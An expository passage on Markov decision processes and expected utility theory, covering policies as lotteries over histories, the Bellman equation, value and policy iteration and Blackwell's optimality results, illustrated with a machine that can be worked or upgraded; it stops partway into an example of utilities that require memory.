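# Markov decision processes and choice over universe histories

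## Markov decision processes, histories and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Operations researchers and engineers have used the model since the 1950s in areas such as inventory control and telecommunications. It is also the standard description of the task in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical rewards. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on MDPs, lists other names for the theory, including stochastic dynamic programming and discrete-time stochastic control.

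The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy determines the probability of each complete history of the world, but not which one occurs, because every step involves chance. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a gamble over whole histories. Expected utility theory covers choice among gambles, so we can apply it to an agent's entire future at once, as a well-known line of argument about self-improving machines does.

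### The parts of the model

An MDP has a set $S$ of states and, for each state $s$, a set $A(s)$ of actions the agent can take there. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$; for each $s$ and $a$, they sum to 1 over all $s'$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. A starting distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The horizon is the number of steps, finite or infinite.

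An "agent" here is whatever makes the decisions, and it need not be alive. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, prefer the term "decision maker", and one of their examples is a retailer's software that checks the stock every midnight and decides how much to order. The steps are the successive points at which the agent makes a decision, and they need not be equally spaced in time.

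Over an infinite horizon the rewards may add up to infinity, and then totals no longer tell policies apart. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future:

$$R = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The University of Alberta's *Introduction* to its course on reinforcement learning theory shows that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, rewards after the first $H$ steps contribute at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ to this sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the whole sum can be at most 10, and rewards after step 50 can add at most about 0.05. In effect, a discounting agent has a finite horizon, though without a sharp cutoff.

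Puterman and Chan give two reasons to discount, apart from convenience. When rewards are money, a unit now is worth more than a unit later. For other rewards, discounting can account for the chance that the process ends early. If the process stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total up to that random end equals the expected discounted total of the same process if it never stopped. Their example is an animal that forages under a constant risk of predators. The University of Alberta notes say that discounting may misdescribe the problem, and list as alternatives a finite horizon, an undiscounted infinite sum where that sum exists, and the long-run average reward per step.

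Authors also disagree about which of these parts belong to the model. The Alberta notes define an MDP as the five-part object $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$ and introduce the starting distribution separately. Puterman and Chan include the horizon and the rewards, but treat discounting as one of several criteria for judging policies. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, uses a single function that gives the joint probability of the next state and reward. These choices don't affect the mathematics, but it helps to distinguish the parts that determine what can happen and how probably (the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting distribution) from those that only rank what happens (the rewards and the discount factor).

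For example, suppose a machine can be basic, improved or broken. The agent, which could be the machine's control program, can work or upgrade while the machine is basic. Once the machine is improved or broken, it stays that way, and the agent can only work.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | work | basic | 1 |
| basic | upgrade | improved with probability 0.8, broken with probability 0.2 | 0 |
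| improved | work | improved | 2 |
| broken | work | broken | 0 |

The machine starts out basic and runs for three steps, and a reward counts the same at whichever step it arrives.

### What the Markov property claims

The name of the model comes from an assumption about the transitions. For every step $t$ and every possible past,

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s' \mid s_t, a_t).$$

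The Markov property means that once the current state and action are known, the rest of the past adds nothing to a prediction of the next state.

Under the Markov assumption, the past can still affect what happens next, provided that the state includes every part of the past that matters. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, rightly treats the assumption as a restriction on what may count as a state, not on the process itself.

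Suppose that the machine could also stand idle, and that working wore it out a little, so that an upgrade succeeded with probability 0.8 on a fresh machine and 0.6 on one that had worked before. Take two machines that are both basic at the second step, one of which worked at the first step while the other stood idle. If each now upgrades, the first becomes improved with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.8. These two histories are enough to show that the Markov property fails, because the state and action are the same in both cases but the probabilities differ. Splitting "basic" into "basic and fresh" and "basic and worn" gives four states instead of three and restores the property, although the machine's past still affects its future just as before.

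This repair is always possible, because the state at each step can be defined as everything that has happened so far. The next state then trivially depends on the past only through the current state. But no state ever recurs, and the number of states grows with every step, so nothing the agent learns in one state applies directly to another. Assuming the Markov property therefore rules out almost nothing unless one also assumes that some manageable set of states has it.

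Whether a sequence of observations has the Markov property can depend on how the agent acts. If the agent always upgrades at the first step, the three labels of the wearing machine have the property, because no worn machine ever attempts an upgrade. But the purpose of the model is to compare different ways of acting, so this is a poor reason to call the labels states. Szepesvári therefore reserves the word "state" for an observation that keeps the property under every way of choosing actions based only on the past, and he complains that the literature often uses the word under weaker conditions.

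Puterman and Chan point out that "Markov" in the name describes the rewards and transition probabilities, and that the agent can still generate a process that is not Markov. An agent with a memory may base its actions on things that happened long ago, and then the sequence of states and actions need not be a Markov chain (a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before).

### Histories and policies

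The history up to step $t$ is the sequence of states and actions so far,

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t),$$

and a complete history runs to the end of the process, or forever if the process has no end. There is no need to record the rewards as well, because anyone who has the states and actions can look them up in the reward function.

A policy specifies how the agent acts after each history. In the most general case, it gives the probability $\pi_t(a \mid h_t)$ that the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$ after the history $h_t$. There are six kinds of policy, which differ in how much of the history they use and whether they are randomized.

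| What the action depends on | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| the whole history (history-dependent) | $a_t = d_t(h_t)$ | $\pi_t(a \mid h_t)$ |
| the current state and the step number (Markov) | $a_t = d_t(s_t)$ | $\pi_t(a \mid s_t)$ |
| the current state only (stationary) | $a_t = d(s_t)$ | $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ |

Each row is a special case of the row above it, and a deterministic policy is a randomised one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. For the machine, "always work" is stationary and deterministic. So is "upgrade, then work", because it follows the fixed rule of upgrading when the machine is basic and working otherwise. "Work at the first step, upgrade at the second" is Markov but not stationary, since it prescribes two different actions for the same state. "Toss a coin whenever the machine is basic" is stationary and randomised. No policy in this example can depend on more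 of the history than the current state and step, because a machine that is still basic must have worked at every earlier step, and the other two states allow only one action. If the machine could also stand idle, "upgrade at the third step only if the machine was idle at the first" would depend on the earlier history.

Authors use some of the terms in the table differently. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that there is no general agreement on whether a "stationary" policy can be randomised, and that some authors use "deterministic" only for policies that are also stationary.

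A policy may use only the past. The rule "upgrade exactly when the upgrade is going to succeed" is therefore not a policy, because it depends on the outcome of a chance event that has not happened yet. An agent with access to such information could succeed more often than the transition probabilities allow, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ would no longer describe what follows its actions.

### The probability of a history

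Once a policy is in place, the probability of any finite history follows from the chain rule, by which the probability of a sequence of events is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The starting distribution supplies the probability of $s_0$. The policy then supplies the probability of $a_0$ given $s_0$, and the transition probabilities that of $s_1$ given both. By the Markov property each transition factor needs only the latest state and action, whereas the policy's factor may need the whole history. For a process of $T$ steps,

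$$\Pr(h_T) = \mu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the factors $\pi_t$ are up to the agent.

For the machine the calculation is short. Under "upgrade, then work", the history in which the upgrade succeeds has probability $1 \times (1 \times 0.8) \times (1 \times 1) \times (1 \times 1) = 0.8$. Here are all the complete histories that the two stationary deterministic policies can produce:

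| Complete history | Total reward | Probability under "always work" | Probability under "upgrade, then work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic, work, basic, work, basic, work, basic | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| basic, upgrade, improved, work, improved, work, improved | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| basic, upgrade, broken, work, broken, work, broken | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

"Always work" yields 3 for certain. "Upgrade, then work" yields an expected total of $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0 = 3.2$, which is slightly better. If the upgrade succeeded with a probability below 0.75, always working would be better. Discounting can also reverse the order, because upgrading gives up a reward now for a chance of more later. At $\gamma = 0.9$ upgrading is still slightly ahead, 2.74 against 2.71, but at $\gamma = 0.8$ it is behind, 2.30 against 2.44.

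When the horizon is infinite, the product formula can give every individual history a probability of zero. For example, if the policy gives each action in an endless history a probability of one half, the product for that history contains a factor of one half for every step, so it is zero. Probabilities are therefore assigned first to sets of endless histories, such as the set of all histories that begin in a certain way. Each of these sets has the probability that the finite formula gives to its shared beginning. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem guarantees that the probabilities of all the finite beginnings determine exactly one distribution over endless histories. Feinberg and Shwartz report that this distribution is sometimes called a "strategic measure".

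A policy and a starting point together determine a unique distribution over complete histories. This result is now standard, and *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) states it without proof. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses it for history-dependent randomised policies, the widest class, over a finite number of steps.

### Which lotteries a policy can reach

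Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. If the outcomes are complete histories, each policy determines a lottery, so an agent that chooses a policy is choosing a lottery.

An agent's choice of policy can produce only some of the probability distributions over histories. *The Fundamental Theorem*, the second lecture of the Alberta course RL Theory, lists the conditions these distributions must meet: the first state follows the starting distribution, each action follows the policy, and each next state follows the transition probabilities. The agent can change the policy but not the starting distribution or the transition probabilities.

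In the machine example, no policy can produce most lotteries over histories. Over three steps there are seven complete histories. In one the agent never upgrades, and in the other six it upgrades at the first, second or third step, with a good or a bad outcome. A lottery over seven histories has six free parameters, whereas a policy has three, one for the probability of upgrading at each step if the machine is still basic. The reachable lotteries form a tetrahedron, a three-dimensional solid, inside a six-dimensional space, with one corner for each deterministic policy (upgrade at the first, second or third step, or never). In every reachable lottery, a successful upgrade at a given step is exactly four times as probable as a failed upgrade at the same step. No policy can therefore make the best history, with its total of 4, certain. If a policy gives that history a probability of 0.5, for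 example, it gives the history in which the first-step upgrade fails a probability of 0.125.

An agent's preferences can extend beyond the options available in an MDP. The agent may prefer a guaranteed improvement to every available option, and classical expected utility theory assumes preferences over all lotteries on the outcomes, whether or not any policy can produce them. The agent can never act on most of these preferences within the MDP.

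Restricting the kind of policy shrinks the reachable set further, and whether that is a loss depends on what the agent cares about. In a two-step example, the basic machine can again stand idle, this time without any wear. One policy tosses a coin once to decide between working and idling, then repeats the same action. A second policy tosses a fresh coin at each step. Both policies work with probability one half at each step, but they produce different lotteries over histories. The first produces only "work, work" and "idle, idle", while the second gives equal chances to all four combinations. An agent that wanted to work exactly once would never succeed with the first policy and would succeed half the time with the second.

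This pattern is general. *Markovian Policy*, a page of lecture notes, proves that for any history-dependent policy and any starting state there is a randomised Markov policy with the same probability of each state and action at each step. In state $s$ at step $t$, the new policy takes each action with the probability that the old policy would take it there, averaged over all the pasts that lead to $s$. The probabilities at each step match, but the dependence between steps within a history may differ, as it did with the coins.

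Expected sums of rewards depend only on the step-by-step probabilities, so for them the difference is invisible. RL Theory makes this exact for the discounted case. Define the occupancy of a state and action as the discounted sum of the probabilities of being in that state and taking that action,

$$\nu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The policy's value, its expected discounted reward, is then $\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. For any policy and starting distribution, some stationary policy (possibly randomised) has the same occupancies and so the same value. In each state, it chooses actions in proportion to their occupancies there. This stationary policy depends on the starting distribution, and for some policies with memory, no single stationary policy has the same value from every starting state.

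An agent that maximises expected summed reward therefore needs no memory beyond the current state. This is a large part of why the theory is tractable, because the Bellman equation can compute a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it, ignoring how the agent got there. An agent whose preferences are over the history as a whole, rather than a sum of rewards, may also need to remember earlier states and actions.

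The lotteries don't depend on the rewards, since no reward appears in the formula for the probability of a history. The same machine's histories can therefore be ranked by another standard. Puterman and Chan allow for a utility function on the entire sequence of rewards, a real-valued function whose expected value ranks the lotteries, and they use the square root as an example of risk aversion. If we apply the square root to the machine's total rewards, "always work" scores $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and "upgrade, then work" scores $0.8 \times \sqrt{4} = 1.6$. This reverses their order, although the histories and their probabilities are unchanged. Puterman and Chan acknowledge that most work on MDPs considers only the risk-neutral case, which ranks lotteries by the expected value of the rewards themselves.

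### The state of the whole world

The state is usually small. Puterman and Chan define it as the relevant information available to the decision maker, such as a stock level or the length of a queue. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office and has two states, battery high and battery low. The model represents the desks, people and cans only through the expected number of cans per search.

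In philosophical arguments about agents, the state is usually the complete state of the world. A complete history is then a universe history, which includes everything that ever happens, whether or not the agent perceives it. The same equations hold with a different set in place of $S$, but this interpretation changes what one commits to by using the model.

When a state contains everything in the universe, the Markov property is closer to a claim about nature than a modelling choice. A modeller who finds that a robot's battery level does not suffice for prediction can add the robot's position, but there is nothing to add to a complete state. If the probabilities of the next complete state still depended on states before the current one, this would be a fact about how the world works, although the modeller could still restore the Markov property by including the past in the state.

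Universe histories are also detailed enough to express any preference about what happens. In the three-state model, two runs in which the upgrade succeeds at the first step are the same outcome, but they may be different universe histories. For instance, the parts may have come from a warehouse in the first run and from a neighbouring machine in the second, and that machine then stopped. A utility function over universe histories can rank the first run above the second, but one over the machine's own states and actions cannot.

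The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe them, a problem the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. With $d$ two-valued features there are $2^d$ possible states, so 300 features already give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. No one computes an optimal policy over descriptions of the universe. At this scale the MDP is a way to state what an agent's choice is about, and arguments based on it cannot rely on algorithms for finding optimal policies.

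A Markov decision process always has a boundary between agent and environment, though it can be placed differently for different purposes. Sutton and Barto place it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, so a robot's motors, an animal's muscles and even the process that computes the rewards count as part of the environment. A state of the whole world, by contrast, includes the agent's body and the control program that picks the actions. In the machine example, an upgrade changes only the pay from work, but in a complete description it might also change the program that is following the policy.

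The agent cannot see such a state. The policies in the table above may respond to any difference in the state, however remote, but a real agent has only its percepts, which are whatever it receives from its environment at each step. This is called partial observability, and it calls for policies that act on the agent's interaction history, its own record of actions and percepts. Such policies must treat alike any two universe histories that have looked the same to the agent so far. They can therefore reach even fewer lotteries.

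## Expected utility and dynamic programming, 1944–1965

Every policy gives the agent a lottery over complete histories. To choose a policy well, the agent needs a ranking of these lotteries and a method for finding the policy whose lottery ranks highest. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based on axioms in the 1940s, defines which rankings are consistent. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best policy when lotteries are ranked by expected total reward. However, an agent can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility and still have preferences for which no policy based on the current state alone is optimal.

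### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann, a mathematician, and Morgenstern, an economist, set out their theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a proof of the theorem in 1947. Write $L \succeq M$ if the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$, and $L \sim M$ if it is indifferent between them. The mixture $pL + (1-p)N$ is the lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and to $N$ otherwise. In their modern form, the axioms are:

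- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$ (or both).
- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- Continuity: if $L \succeq M \succeq N$, there is a probability $p$ for which $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$.
- Independence: for any lottery $N$ and any $p$ above 0, $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$.

An agent that cannot compare two histories violates completeness. An agent violates continuity if it considers some outcome so bad that it would not accept any risk of it, however small, for an ordinary gain.

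Independence is less obvious, and people often violate it. Suppose an agent prefers a total reward of 3 for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4 (with 0 otherwise), but prefers a 0.2 chance of 4 to a 0.25 chance of 3. The last two lotteries are the first two, each mixed with a 0.75 chance of 0, so independence requires the agent's ranking to stay the same. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to choices of this kind in 1953.

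The same numbers describe the machine from the previous section, which over three steps earns 3 if the agent always works and has a 0.8 chance of earning 4 if the agent upgrades first. Suppose the machine has a 0.75 chance of arriving broken. Before it arrives, the agent plans to upgrade it. If it arrives in working order, the agent prefers to work without upgrading, so it abandons its plan. Some later authors, including Omohundro, defend the axioms by arguing that others could exploit an agent that violates them.

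An agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L \succeq M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x M(x)\,u(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under $L$. The function is unique up to its scale and zero point: any other function that represents the same preferences has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$.

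The proof shows how one could measure the utility function. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome $x$ in between has a probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting $x$ for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The utility $u(x)$ is defined as that $p$. Independence allows us to replace every outcome in a lottery $L$ with its matching gamble, which leaves a lottery between only the best and worst outcomes. This lottery gives the best outcome with probability $\sum_x L(x)\,u(x)$, and the agent prefers whichever lottery makes that probability larger.

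For the three-step machine, the best history is a successful upgrade at the first step and the worst is a failed one. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected total reward is indifferent between "always work" and a gamble that gives the best history with probability 0.75 and the worst otherwise. For a risk-averse agent that uses the square root of the total, that probability is $\sqrt{3}/\sqrt{4} \approx 0.87$. Upgrading at once gives the best history with probability 0.8, so the first agent upgrades and the risk-averse agent works. No policy offers the gambles with probabilities 0.75 and 0.87, so each agent's utility function is based on preferences that the agent could never reveal by operating the machine.

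Only the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so ratios of utility differences are meaningful but the utility of a single history is not. Adding a constant to the reward at every step likewise leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as all histories are equally long. If some policies end the process early, a positive constant favours longer histories and a negative one penalises them, so the ranking may change.

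### Histories as outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what an outcome is. It can be a sum of money, a meal or a complete history, provided that the agent ranks lotteries over whatever the outcomes are. If they are complete histories, the utility function assigns a number to each sequence $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$, and the value of a policy is

$$U(\pi) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\, u(h).$$

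The axioms don't require $u$ to be a sum over steps. They allow an agent, for example, to assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it works exactly once and 0 to all others, or to judge a history by its worst moment.

The sum above fails for endless histories when each has probability zero. Herstein and Milnor (1953) extended the theorem to any set of objects that can be mixed like lotteries, including the set of probability distributions over endless histories. Their version gives each lottery $L$ a number $U(L)$, and the number for a mixture is the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. But writing $U(L)$ as the average of a utility function on individual histories requires a further continuity assumption. Without one, the agent's ranking of individual histories need not determine its ranking of lotteries in which every history has probability zero.

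### The agent's own probabilities

The theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, as with a fair roulette wheel, but the probability that an upgrade succeeds is rarely known so well. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from the agent's preferences.

Savage's "state" is a complete specification of everything the agent is uncertain about, which differs from the state of an MDP. The difference is easiest to see in the notation of MIT's *6.231 Dynamic Programming*, a set of lecture slides. There the next state is a function of the current state, the agent's control (its action) and a random disturbance:

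$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

For the machine, let the disturbance at each step be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let an upgrade succeed if the number is below 0.8. A state in Savage's sense is then the full list of these numbers, and an "act" assigns a consequence to every such list. Each deterministic policy is an act, because the policy and the list together determine the history.

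Savage's axioms, however, concern preferences over all acts, including some that are not policies, such as "upgrade exactly when the upgrade is going to succeed."

Savage's best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event occurs, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. This axiom plays the role of independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Savage derived from the full set of axioms a unique probability distribution over states and a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point. His proof requires infinitely many states because he measured an event's probability by dividing the states into ever smaller events.

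Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter derivation in 1963. They allowed the consequence of an act to be a lottery with known odds, so that an agent could bet both on a horse race, where the odds are a matter of opinion, and on a roulette wheel. They applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to these acts and also assumed that the agent ranks roulette lotteries the same way whichever horse wins. The derivation works even with a finite number of states. The agent's probability that an upgrade will succeed is the $p$ at which it is indifferent between receiving a prize if the upgrade succeeds and receiving the same prize with a known chance $p$.

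On this reading, the transition probabilities of an MDP can be the agent's beliefs. An agent with badly wrong beliefs may satisfy every axiom and still break most of the machines it upgrades.

### Deriving the Bellman equation

Bellman worked at the RAND Corporation in California on problems that involve a sequence of decisions. He recalled that he named his method "dynamic programming" because it was "something not even a Congressman could object to" (quoted in Dreyfus, 2002).

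Bellman (1954) argues in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that finding the best policy by comparing the expected rewards of all policies quickly becomes impractical. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, there are $3^{200}$ deterministic Markov policies, or about $10^{95}$. He thinks this approach demands too much information, since an agent in the middle of a process only needs to know what to do in its current state. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first state and first decision were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state.

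To turn the principle into an equation, let $V_n(s)$ be the largest expected discounted reward that the agent can get in $n$ steps from state $s$, with $V_0(s) = 0$. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and the next state is $s'$. The reward it has just received is the same for every way of continuing, so it doesn't affect which continuation is best. Discounting multiplies all the later rewards by the same positive number $\gamma$, which doesn't affect it either. By the Markov property, the probabilities of what follows depend on $s'$ and not on how the agent got there. The best the agent can expect from $s'$ on is therefore $V_{n-1}(s')$. Averaging over the possible next states and choosing the best action gives

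$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big].$$

For the example with 10 states, this means evaluating the bracket 30 times for each of the 20 steps, or 600 times in all.

If the process never ends, there are just as many steps left after an action as before it, so the same function appears on both sides:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

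This is the Bellman equation, and $V^*(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$.

One of Bellman's examples shows why the best action can differ from the one with the highest immediate expected yield. A miner has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left in the chosen mine or destroys the machine permanently. Suppose that the next use would extract 100 kg from Anaconda with probability 0.6, or 50 kg from Bonanza with probability 0.9. Anaconda has the higher immediate expectation, 60 kg against 45. But mining Anaconda first and Bonanza second yields an expected $60 + 0.6 \times 45 = 87$ kg, while the reverse order yields $45 + 0.9 \times 60 = 99$ kg. Bellman's solution is to pick the mine with the larger ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, where the loss is the chance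 of destroying the machine. The ratio is 150 for Anaconda and 450 for Bonanza, so the miner should start with Bonanza. Bellman adds that this rule fails in more complicated processes, as a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro shows.

When chance is involved, the return of a policy is random, so there is no single number to maximise. Bellman proposes judging a policy by its expected return, "some average value of the function of the final state", but gives no argument for using the average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supply one. They show that an agent that satisfies their axioms maximises the expected value of some function of outcomes. They don't show that this function is the one Bellman starts from, such as kilograms of gold.

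The principle of optimality also depends on independence. The agent that plans to upgrade the machine if it arrives in working order, and then prefers not to, has no plan that is best both before and after the delivery. For such an agent, working backwards from the end can give a different policy from the one it likes best at the start.

### Solving the machine example

Now let the machine run forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. An improved machine earns 2 at every step, so its value is $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. A broken machine has a value of 0. For the basic machine the Bellman equation is

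$$V^*(\text{basic}) = \max\big[\, 1 + 0.9\,V^*(\text{basic}),\;\; 0.9\,(0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 0) \,\big].$$

Upgrading immediately is worth $0.9 \times 16 = 14.4$. Always working is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Working once and then upgrading is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 14.4 = 13.96$, so upgrading immediately is optimal, with a value of 14.4.

For a general discount factor, always working is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and upgrading is worth $1.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so upgrading is better when $\gamma > 1/1.6 = 0.625$. Over three steps, working was still better at $\gamma = 0.8$, because a successful upgrade could raise the reward for only two of them.

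This equation was easy to solve by hand because the improved and broken machines never change. In general, the value of each state depends on the values of many others, and the maximum makes the equations nonlinear. The usual methods for solving them are value iteration and policy iteration.

Value iteration starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. As *Dynamic Programming*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, puts it, the algorithm comes from turning the equation into an assignment. If the first guess is zero, the guess after $n$ rounds is exactly $V_n$, the best value for a process of $n$ steps. For the machine at $\gamma = 0.9$ it develops as follows:

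| Round $n$ | Value of improved | Value of basic | Best action when basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | work |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | work |
| 3 | 5.42 | 2.74 | upgrade |
| 4 | 6.88 | 3.90 | upgrade |
| 10 | 13.03 | 8.82 | upgrade |
| 50 | 19.90 | 14.32 | upgrade |
| limit | 20 | 14.4 | upgrade |

The best action settles at the third round, long before the values do.

Value iteration always converges when $\gamma$ is below 1. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in any state. After one update, the bracket for each action differs by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the guesses enter it only as an average multiplied by $\gamma$. The maxima over actions therefore also differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Repeated updates bring every guess toward $V^*$, the one function that the update leaves unchanged. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision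 Problems* uses contractions in this way to show that an optimal stationary policy exists.

Policy iteration arose from a commercial problem. Howard (2002) recalls working for the retailer Sears, Roebuck on which customers should get a catalogue. His model had about 50 states, with a transition every season, and the reward was the marginal profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer produced a policy that accepted a lower immediate return to reach better states later. Howard reports that the predicted gain in profitability was a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and that results from the full set of customers closely matched the prediction.

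The experience made him suspect there was a more direct way to compute the best policy, and he found one after about six months. Because the Sears work was confidential, Howard (1960) presented the method in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* with artificial examples, including one about a toymaker.

Policy iteration alternates between evaluation and improvement. To evaluate a stationary policy $d$, drop the maximum from the Bellman equation and solve

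$$V^d(s) = r(s,d(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,d(s))\, V^d(s'),$$

which is a set of ordinary linear equations with one unknown per state. To improve the policy, look in each state for an action that would be better than $d(s)$ if the agent took it once and then went back to $d$. If there is such an action, adopt it whenever that state occurs. Then evaluate the new policy, and continue until no state offers an improvement.

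For the machine, the method starts with the policy "always work", whose value is 10 in the basic state and 20 in the improved state. Upgrading once would be worth $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 20 = 14.4$ in the basic state, which is more than 10, so the new policy upgrades there and has a value of 14.4. Working once and then upgrading would be worth only 13.96, so the method stops after two evaluations.

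No round of improvement can make the policy worse. If taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy is better than following the old policy throughout, taking the new action every time is at least as good as taking it once. The value rises until the method stops, so the method never returns to an earlier policy, and it must stop because there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. At that point no action improves on the current policy in any state, so the policy's value satisfies the Bellman equation.

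Bellman had already proposed a similar method in 1954 under the name "approximation in policy space". It computes the exact value of a guessed policy, then repeatedly applies the value iteration update, so the values never decrease from one round to the next. Howard's method instead evaluates every new policy exactly. When asked whether Bellman's work had influenced him, Howard said he had not known of Bellman's ideas on policy iteration, though his adviser might have.

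### When a stationary policy is enough

In the table for value iteration, the agent should work if one or two steps remain and upgrade if more remain, so the best policy for a finite process may depend on the step number. In an endless process the number of remaining steps never changes, which suggests that the best action in a state shouldn't change either. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, observes that policy improvement seems to assume this, and that for discount factors below 1 the assumption follows easily from theorems by the statistician David Blackwell.

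Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, shows that any discounted problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

The argument is short. Let $d$ be a policy that picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Compare it with any other policy, which may use memory and toss coins. Whatever action the other policy takes, its expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value $V^*$ of the next state is at most $V^*$ of the current state, because $V^*$ takes the maximum over all actions. Applying this inequality for $n$ steps in a row gives

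$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_n)\big] \;\le\; V^*(s_0).$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks to zero, so the other policy's value is at most $V^*(s_0)$. For $d$, every step is an equality, so $d$ achieves $V^*(s_0)$. RL Theory calls this result the "Fundamental Theorem of Dynamic Programming".

The policy $d$ is optimal from every starting state at once, which is more than matching occupancies could guarantee.

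The theorem requires the sets to be finite. If an agent can name any whole number $k$ and receives a reward of $1 - 1/k$, there is always a better action, so no policy is optimal. With uncountably many states, the optimal value function may also be too irregular for the expectation in the Bellman equation to be defined. Blackwell met this problem in 1965 when he extended the discounted theory to general sets. According to an abstract in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica, his 1970 version of the result is that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal.

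*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) studies how the best total undiscounted reward over $N$ steps grows with $N$. Bellman applies this to a machine with several possible sources of failure, where the state records how many items the machine has made since someone last examined each source. He proves that the best total grows in proportion to $N$, at the same rate from every starting state, if every transition probability exceeds some fixed positive number. The upgradable machine violates this condition because it never changes once it is improved or broken. An improved machine earns 2 per step, and a broken one earns nothing.

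Blackwell handled the undiscounted problem by letting the discount factor approach 1. Brown University's *Blackwell Optimality* states that, for finite sets of states and actions, a single stationary policy is optimal for all discount factors above some threshold. For the machine, that policy is to upgrade, and the threshold is 0.625. An agent that knows its discount factor is above the threshold can therefore choose a policy without knowing the exact value.

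### Utilities that require memory

Blackwell's theorem applies to discounted sums of rewards, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows any utility function on histories. A small example shows the difference. The first state of a process is A or B, each with probability one half. The next state is always C, where the agent says "A" or "B" and the process ends. The agent's utility is 1 if it names the first state and 0 otherwise.

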